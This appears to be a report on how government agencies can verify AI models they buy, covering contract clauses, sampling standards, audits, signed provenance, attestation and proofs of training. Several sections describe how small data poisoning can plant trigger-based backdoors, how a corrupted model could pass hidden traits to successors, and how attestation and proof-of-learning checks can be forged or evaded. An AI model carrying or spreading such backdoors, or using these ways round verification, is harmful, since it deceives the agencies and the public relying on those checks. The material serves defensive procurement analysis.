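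Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors reveal sensitive technical data such as model weights. This protects trade secrets and probably attracts more bidders. But without the weights, the agency cannot scan a closed model for backdoors or compare it with the original base model.

The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too. It also does not require the disclosures for models acquired under a free open-source licence. Agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and should do so before extending them. Hickok criticises this as weak scrutiny.

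Even an honest vendor may know little about its product. The memorandum acknowledges that a reseller can usually supply less information than the original developer.

### What a contract adds

A contract makes the vendor answerable for what it has said. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a US defence department memorandum of 20 October 2026 that implements M-26-04. The memorandum has three templates: a form for choosing which disclosures to require, instructions for bidders, and contract wording. Compliance with the White House rules is mandatory, but each part of the department may adapt the templates to the risk of a purchase.

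MeriTalk reports that the guidance gives a contractor 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output appears to break the principles. The guidance also covers subcontractors and treats compliance as a material term, which gives the department grounds to act if the contractor refuses to correct a problem. A repair could take longer than the response. An office that processes 200,000 files a year would put about 12,000 through the system in those three weeks, so the agency also needs the right to switch the system off in the meantime.

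Critics object mainly to the vagueness of the standard. Lyskawa (2026) reports that officials could apply the guidance's broad language unevenly and that it could deter smaller contractors. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* includes an earlier objection to the department's plan for benchmarks of "model objectivity", on the grounds that it is unclear what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions. A vendor cannot prove that it met a standard nobody can measure, and an agency would have trouble ending a contract for failure to meet one. Defining bias with named groups and a stated measure would help both sides.

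The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a complete contract clause. The contractor must test for bias, give notice before material changes, and check every year that the system still complies. If the contractor breaches the clause and does not fix the breach within a set period, the department can withhold payment, suspend functions, record the failure against the contractor or terminate the contract. However, the contractor carries out the yearly check itself, supplies a summary only on request, and must give notice of changes to training data sources only "to the extent known and disclosable".

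On 19 October 2026, an AI clause became mandatory for new purchases by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model factual. The government can run its own automated tests and suspend a model at any time. If it terminates a contract for cause, the clause caps the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system at 25% of the affected order, which is $500,000 on a $2 million order.

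Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told FedScoop (*‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*) that the changes show how unworkable the original requirement was "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but worried about the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that could mean different things to different people.

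The GSA clause also requires contractors to report a material violation within 72 hours of having "actual knowledge" of it, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Because the deadline starts only when the vendor knows of a violation, a vendor can avoid reporting violations by not looking for them. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a contractor can also be responsible for a model it does not control, and may depend on that model's developer to learn of changes and incidents. The agency's contract should therefore require the vendor to have matching terms with its own suppliers.

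### China's thresholds for training data

The US rules mostly require vendors to disclose what they did, while China has set requirements for the process itself. Its cybersecurity standards committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* in 2024, and a national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The details below come from the 2024 text, so anyone using them in a contract should check them against the national standard.

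The 2024 text covers several of the controls that a buyer might want:

- **Data:** A provider must not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. For the whole dataset, people must check at least 4,000 random items and find at least 96% acceptable. Keyword filters or classifiers must also check at least 10% of the data and find at least 98% acceptable.
- **Labellers:** Labellers need training and must pass a test. The same person may not label and review data in the same task.
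- **Base models:** A provider that builds on another company's base model must use one registered with the authorities.

These requirements are easier to check than a promise of neutrality. The manual check allows up to 160 unacceptable items in a sample of 4,000. If 5% of the items in a dataset were unacceptable, a sample would contain 200 of them on average, and the dataset would have only about a 0.2% chance of passing, provided the inspectors recognised unacceptable items.

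These sampling checks cannot rule out a small, deliberate attack. A dataset of one billion documents could contain nearly 40 million bad ones and have a good chance of passing. If the dataset contained 250 poisoned documents, the sample would have about a 0.1% chance of including any of them, and finding one would not make the dataset fail. The automated check would cover 100 million documents, including about 25 of the poisoned ones, but it allows two million failures.

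A stricter pass mark would not solve this. If the inspectors read 4,000 documents and found no bad ones, they could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.075% were bad, or 750,000 in a billion. The standard also defines bad content mainly by categories such as violence, discrimination and threats to state security, so a harmless-looking document that teaches a model to respond to a trigger would count as acceptable.

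### Bringing in an outside auditor

An auditor can check whether the vendor does what its documents describe. For example, the auditor could compare the list of people who can edit the training data with the list the agency approved, try to submit a change without a second approval, and ask engineers how they handle emergencies. Three auditors working for four weeks at $200 an hour each would cost $96,000.

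Auditors often examine a sample of records, which works well for common failures. If a vendor made 3,000 changes to its training code and skipped the second approval once, an auditor who checked 60 changes at random would have a 2% chance of finding it. Software can compare all 3,000 changes with the approval log in seconds, so the agency should ask for a full comparison wherever the vendor's records allow it.

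The auditor also needs enough access. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should be able to examine a model's internals, as well as its training code, data and documentation. Under the GSA clause, however, a contractor can support its vetting of subcontractors with the subcontractors' own statements and with existing audits and security certificates, as Legal 500 notes. Those certificates typically cover things like passwords, encryption and backups, and reveal little about what a model learned.

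The agency has to trust that the auditor is competent and independent. If the vendor chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid an awkward finding. The agency can reduce this problem by choosing the auditor itself and receiving the full report directly.

### Tracing a file to its training run

An audit depends on records, which an insider who has corrupted a model may also alter. If the vendor digitally signs each file's hash, anyone can later check that the file has not changed.

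*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) explains how Google applies this idea. It distinguishes a bill of materials, which lists what is in a product, from signed provenance, which also records how it was made. A bill of materials is most useful when someone finds a fault in a component. In 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software, affected millions of applications and devices. Some programs included Log4j through as many as twelve layers of other components, so their owners may not have known they were using it.

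MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since September 2026, the Pentagon has required development teams to keep similar records of the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. For training data, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends a manifest that lists each source, its exact version and hash, its number of tokens, and any processing. It also wants developers to protect the record of how much each source contributed to training, because someone could bias a model by changing those proportions without adding any text.

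Suppose the agency receives a model file and wants to trace it back to its training. With good records, it could do the following (the hashes here are shortened and invented):

1. The agency computes the file's hash, 9f3a, and finds the same hash in a release statement with the vendor's valid signature.
2. It looks up 9f3a in the signed build records. The record says that training job 4812 produced the file from base model 52b0, code c71e, data manifest e80d and settings 1a44, which include the random seed.
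3. It compares 52b0 with the hash that the base model's developer published, and c71e with the code version that two people approved.
4. It checks that the hash of the data manifest is e80d, then reads the manifest to see whether every source was on the approved list.

If an engineer had secretly tuned the model after job 4812, the delivered file would have a different hash and the trail would stop at the second step. The engineer who ran the job could still mislead the agency if they could write the build record. SLSA, an industry framework that Google uses, addresses this at its higher levels by requiring the build system to create the record and sign it with a key that the people running the job cannot access. The system must also record every file that a job reads, or someone could add data that never appears in the manifest.

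A manifest can also help the agency check for a poisoned document after an incident, without revealing the rest of the data. The vendor hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. It gives the agency that final hash at the start. If the agency later learns of a poisoned document, the vendor can prove that the document was in a set of a billion by supplying about 30 intermediate hashes. If the vendor sorted the documents by hash first, it can also prove that a document was absent. This works only for exact copies, because changing one character gives a document a different hash.

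Signing a model takes little computing time. Hashing a 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight takes a little over two minutes at one gigabyte a second. Yet Chaudhuri and colleagues reported in 2024 that developers rarely signed the models they uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, probably because managing the keys took effort. Newer tools such as Sigstore remove much of that work by using short-lived keys linked to a verified identity.

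A valid signature shows who approved a file, but the signer may not know what is in it. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders put malicious code into the process that built updates for a widely used network tool. SolarWinds signed the updates as usual, and thousands of customers installed them.

### What attested hardware can confirm

Hardware attestation makes the agency less reliant on the vendor's records. Some recent processors contain a secret key installed by the manufacturer. When the computer starts a job, the processor hashes the software being loaded and uses its key to sign a report containing those hashes. The agency sends a new random number each time it asks for a report, and the processor includes that number in the report, so the vendor cannot reuse an old report.

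Attestation is particularly useful if the agency sends its files to the vendor's servers. A signed report can show that the server has loaded exactly the weights and code that the agency tested last month, which would reveal a swapped model without the agency needing to hold the weights. In one 2024 benchmark on Nvidia's H100 chips, this protection slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. Attesting a large training run is harder because the attestation has to cover thousands of chips and the connections between them.

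To rely on attestation, the agency must trust the chip maker and anyone who can physically reach the machine. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted the secret keys that Intel processors use for attestation. They could then forge attestation reports, including some for Nvidia chips. The vendor or its cloud provider has the physical access this attack requires, so attestation protects the agency better against a remote intruder than against a determined vendor.

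A genuine report also contains only hashes. The agency still needs someone to examine the code behind them and work out what it does.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's answer

Even examining the code may not be enough. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler translates it into a form that a computer can run. The compiler is itself a program, and programmers usually translate each new version with an older one.

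Thompson described an attack that uses this loop:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, when it translates the Unix login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that when the compiler translates its own source code, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker translates this altered source code once, then restores the original.

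Anyone who now reads the source code of the compiler or the login program will find nothing wrong. But if they use the existing compiler to translate the compiler's clean source code, they get another corrupted compiler, which adds the secret password to the login program.

David A. Wheeler proposed a solution called diverse double-compiling in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 doctoral thesis. The inspector first translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler. The new compiler should behave as the source code specifies, although its file will differ from the original because a different tool made it. The inspector then uses the new compiler to translate the same source code again. If the original compiler does only what its source code specifies, the result should match it bit for bit.

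The second compiler can have faults, as long as they don't affect this comparison. An attacker who corrupted one compiler would therefore also have to corrupt the other in a compatible way. The method also requires both compilers to translate the source code correctly and the suspect one to give the same output every time.

A vendor could use Wheeler's method to check the compilers behind its training software. Language models create a similar loop, because vendors use them to write training data and code for later models. A corrupted model could pass a hidden trait to its successor, even through data that looks harmless. Wheeler's comparison works less well here. If the vendor retrained the successor using an independent model in place of the suspect one, the data and weights would differ even if neither model was corrupted. The agency could compare only how the two successors behaved, and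 would probably miss a backdoor unless its tests happened to include the trigger.

### Repeating a training run

To get the same weights, someone has to repeat the original training run exactly, using the same data in the same order, the same code and software versions, the same random seeds and the same arithmetic.

The arithmetic is difficult because computers round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the first two numbers, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the last 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets a total of 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they split large sums into many parts and may combine the parts in a different order each time. The tiny differences grow over thousands of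 training steps.

Developers can make one type of chip do its calculations in a fixed order, though this usually slows the work. Getting identical results from different types of chip is harder. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh, 2024) describes a way to do it. The trainer calculates with more digits than it needs, rounds the results, and logs how it rounded borderline cases. The auditor repeats the training, follows the log, and gets identical weights. The method worked across three types of Nvidia chip for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million.

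If the auditor's final weights don't match, the two sides can find where the runs diverged without comparing every step. They compare hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. For a run of 100,000 steps, this takes about 17 comparisons. A referee then needs to repeat only one step to see who was right.

Repeating the pretraining of the 70-billion-parameter model costed earlier would cost about another $9 million in computing and require the complete data, which most developers keep secret. The GSA clause distinguishes models with only open weights from "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and data. An agency with enough money could have someone repeat the training of a fully open model. Tuning is much cheaper to repeat. At $2 per chip-hour, repeating a run that used eight chips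 for ten hours would cost about $160, so the agency could reasonably insist on it.

### Checking only parts of a run

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed an approach that takes less computation. The trainer saves copies of the model (checkpoints) throughout training and records which data it used between them. The verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training for each, and checks that the result is close to the next checkpoint, allowing for small differences caused by rounding.

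A dishonest trainer can exploit that tolerance. In 2022 Rui Zhang and colleagues created false training records that passed the checks and took less work to make than real training would. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, a 2023 paper by Congyu Fang and colleagues, describes further weaknesses.

A verifier can also miss undeclared data by checking the wrong intervals. If the trainer used undeclared data in one of 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeats 30 chosen at random, it has a 3% chance of checking that interval. For a large model, a single training step can cover several million tokens, more than enough for a few hundred poisoned documents.

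Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud developed a different test in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A model usually does slightly better on text it has just learned from than on similar text it has not seen, so the verifier tests each checkpoint for this effect on the data the trainer says it had just used. They also included a way for the trainer to commit to a random seed in advance. Their methods caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those then known against proof-of-learning.

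This kind of test is well suited to catching a vendor that claims to have used approved data but mostly used something else. It is much less suited to finding a small addition, because the verifier can test for the effect only on text it has, and a dishonest vendor would not hand over the poisoned documents.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In a proof of training, the vendor first publishes hashes or similar commitments that fix its data and starting weights. It then proves that the agreed training procedure turns those inputs into the delivered weights. The agency can check the proof without seeing the data or repeating the training run.

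These proofs turn the whole calculation into equations and test them at random points. Many use polynomials, which are expressions such as x² + 3x + 1. Two different polynomials of degree d (the highest power of x) can agree at no more than d points. If the vendor claims that two polynomials are the same and the verifier tests them at one point chosen at random from q possibilities, a false claim passes with a chance of at most

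d/q.

If d is one billion and q is 2¹²⁸, that is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰, so one small test can replace checking a billion separate values. Cryptography stops the vendor from changing its polynomials after it learns which point the verifier chose.

Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested their system, Kaizen, on an image classifier with 10 million parameters. The verifier could check a proof in a fraction of a second, but Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years. An earlier system, zkDL, was reportedly faster, taking less than a second per step for a network of about the same size.

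Proofs of tuning have reached larger models because an adapter has far fewer weights to update. The 2025 zkLoRA paper reports that its system could prove LoRA tuning for Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. Such a proof takes the base model as a fixed input and does not cover how that model was trained. Extending these methods to pretraining would be extremely expensive at present. If a proof cost 1,000 times as much as the training, proving the $9 million run would cost $9 billion.

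### When the declared process is the problem

Suppose the vendor's approved data includes a web archive with 250 poisoned documents that nobody has noticed. The manifest lists the archive correctly, every signature is valid, and the attested computers run the approved code. An auditor who repeats the training gets the same weights, including the backdoor. A zero-knowledge proof of the training would also be valid, because training on the declared data does produce the backdoor.

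The same applies to faults that nobody planted. A perfect record of the health-care tool that underestimated Black patients' needs would have shown that its developers trained it to predict cost, as they intended. A buyer could not have learned from that record that cost was the wrong thing to predict. If the vendor alone chose the random seed, a proof would confirm that the vendor used that seed, but not that the vendor chose it honestly.

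Chaudhuri and colleagues similarly leave the quality of a model's behaviour to other papers. Provenance can rule out an undeclared change, or at least make one much harder to hide, but someone still has to read the declaration and judge it. The agency therefore needs someone who understands its casework to review the data sources, the reward signals and the definition of a good summary before training begins, while the vendor can still change them easily.
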